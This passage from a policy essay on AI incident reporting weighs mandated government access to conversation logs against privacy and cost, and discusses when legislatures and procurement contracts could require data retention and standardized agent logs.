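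Using existing agencies could create overlapping reporting requirements. In American cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 requirements, some of them duplicates. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, instead proposes a common federal framework for mandatory, voluntary and public reports, with an independent agency to investigate serious incidents. A single office that received every report and forwarded it to the right agency would provide most of the benefit of both proposals. The US Coast Guard already runs an office like this for events such as chemical spills and railway accidents.

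The strongest objection to mandated access is that a government could use conversation logs to find critics or migrants, whatever the law's original purpose. Stein and colleagues reply to privacy concerns that developers already scan conversations for misuse, mostly by machine, and that overseers could rely on consent or anonymised analysis. But people who have consented to share their chats may behave differently, and the fact that companies scan conversations doesn't justify giving governments the same power. It would be better to keep raw conversations out of government hands and publish every query that officials run, though this would still depend on courts or independent custodians being able to refuse improper queries.

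Cost is a weaker objection, at least for automated analysis. At the price Anthropic published for its Clio system in 2024, analysing all of B's 20 million sessions would cost about $10,000, and A's 200 million about $98,000. Investigators, secure storage and human checks would cost far more. Wei and Heim acknowledge that they haven't done a full cost-benefit analysis and that other policies might achieve the same goals better.

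### Moments that remain open

CSET warned that the opportunity to set up reporting while the stakes were low was disappearing quickly. For some data it has largely disappeared, because developers already train on many consumer conversations, contracts restrict access to business customers' conversations, and nobody can add a central log to model weights that are already public.

A drug may stay on sale for decades under its original terms, but a developer replaces its leading model within months. A legislature that misses one release can therefore attach an access requirement to the next, provided it acts before the developer starts using that model internally. For open-weight models, the last chance to impose the requirement is just before the developer publishes the weights.

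New York's office has the power to add reporting requirements, and it could use that power to require session counts and detection tests before companies get used to sending only descriptions of incidents. Congress could go further by making access to post-deployment data a condition of the approval that the MONITOR Act would require.

Governments can also set requirements as customers, without a new law. Wei and Heim note that White House memoranda in 2024 required contractors to report serious AI incidents to federal agencies. A purchasing contract could also require data retention and give the government a right to run queries, though it would cover only the government's own use.

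Agent logs may offer the best remaining opportunity to standardize data. Stein and colleagues recommend that governments give early support to standards for identifying agents and recording what they do. If thousands of companies first build products around incompatible logs, they will have to convert those logs to a common format before an overseer can run one query across all of them, as Sentinel's insurers had to do with their claims data.
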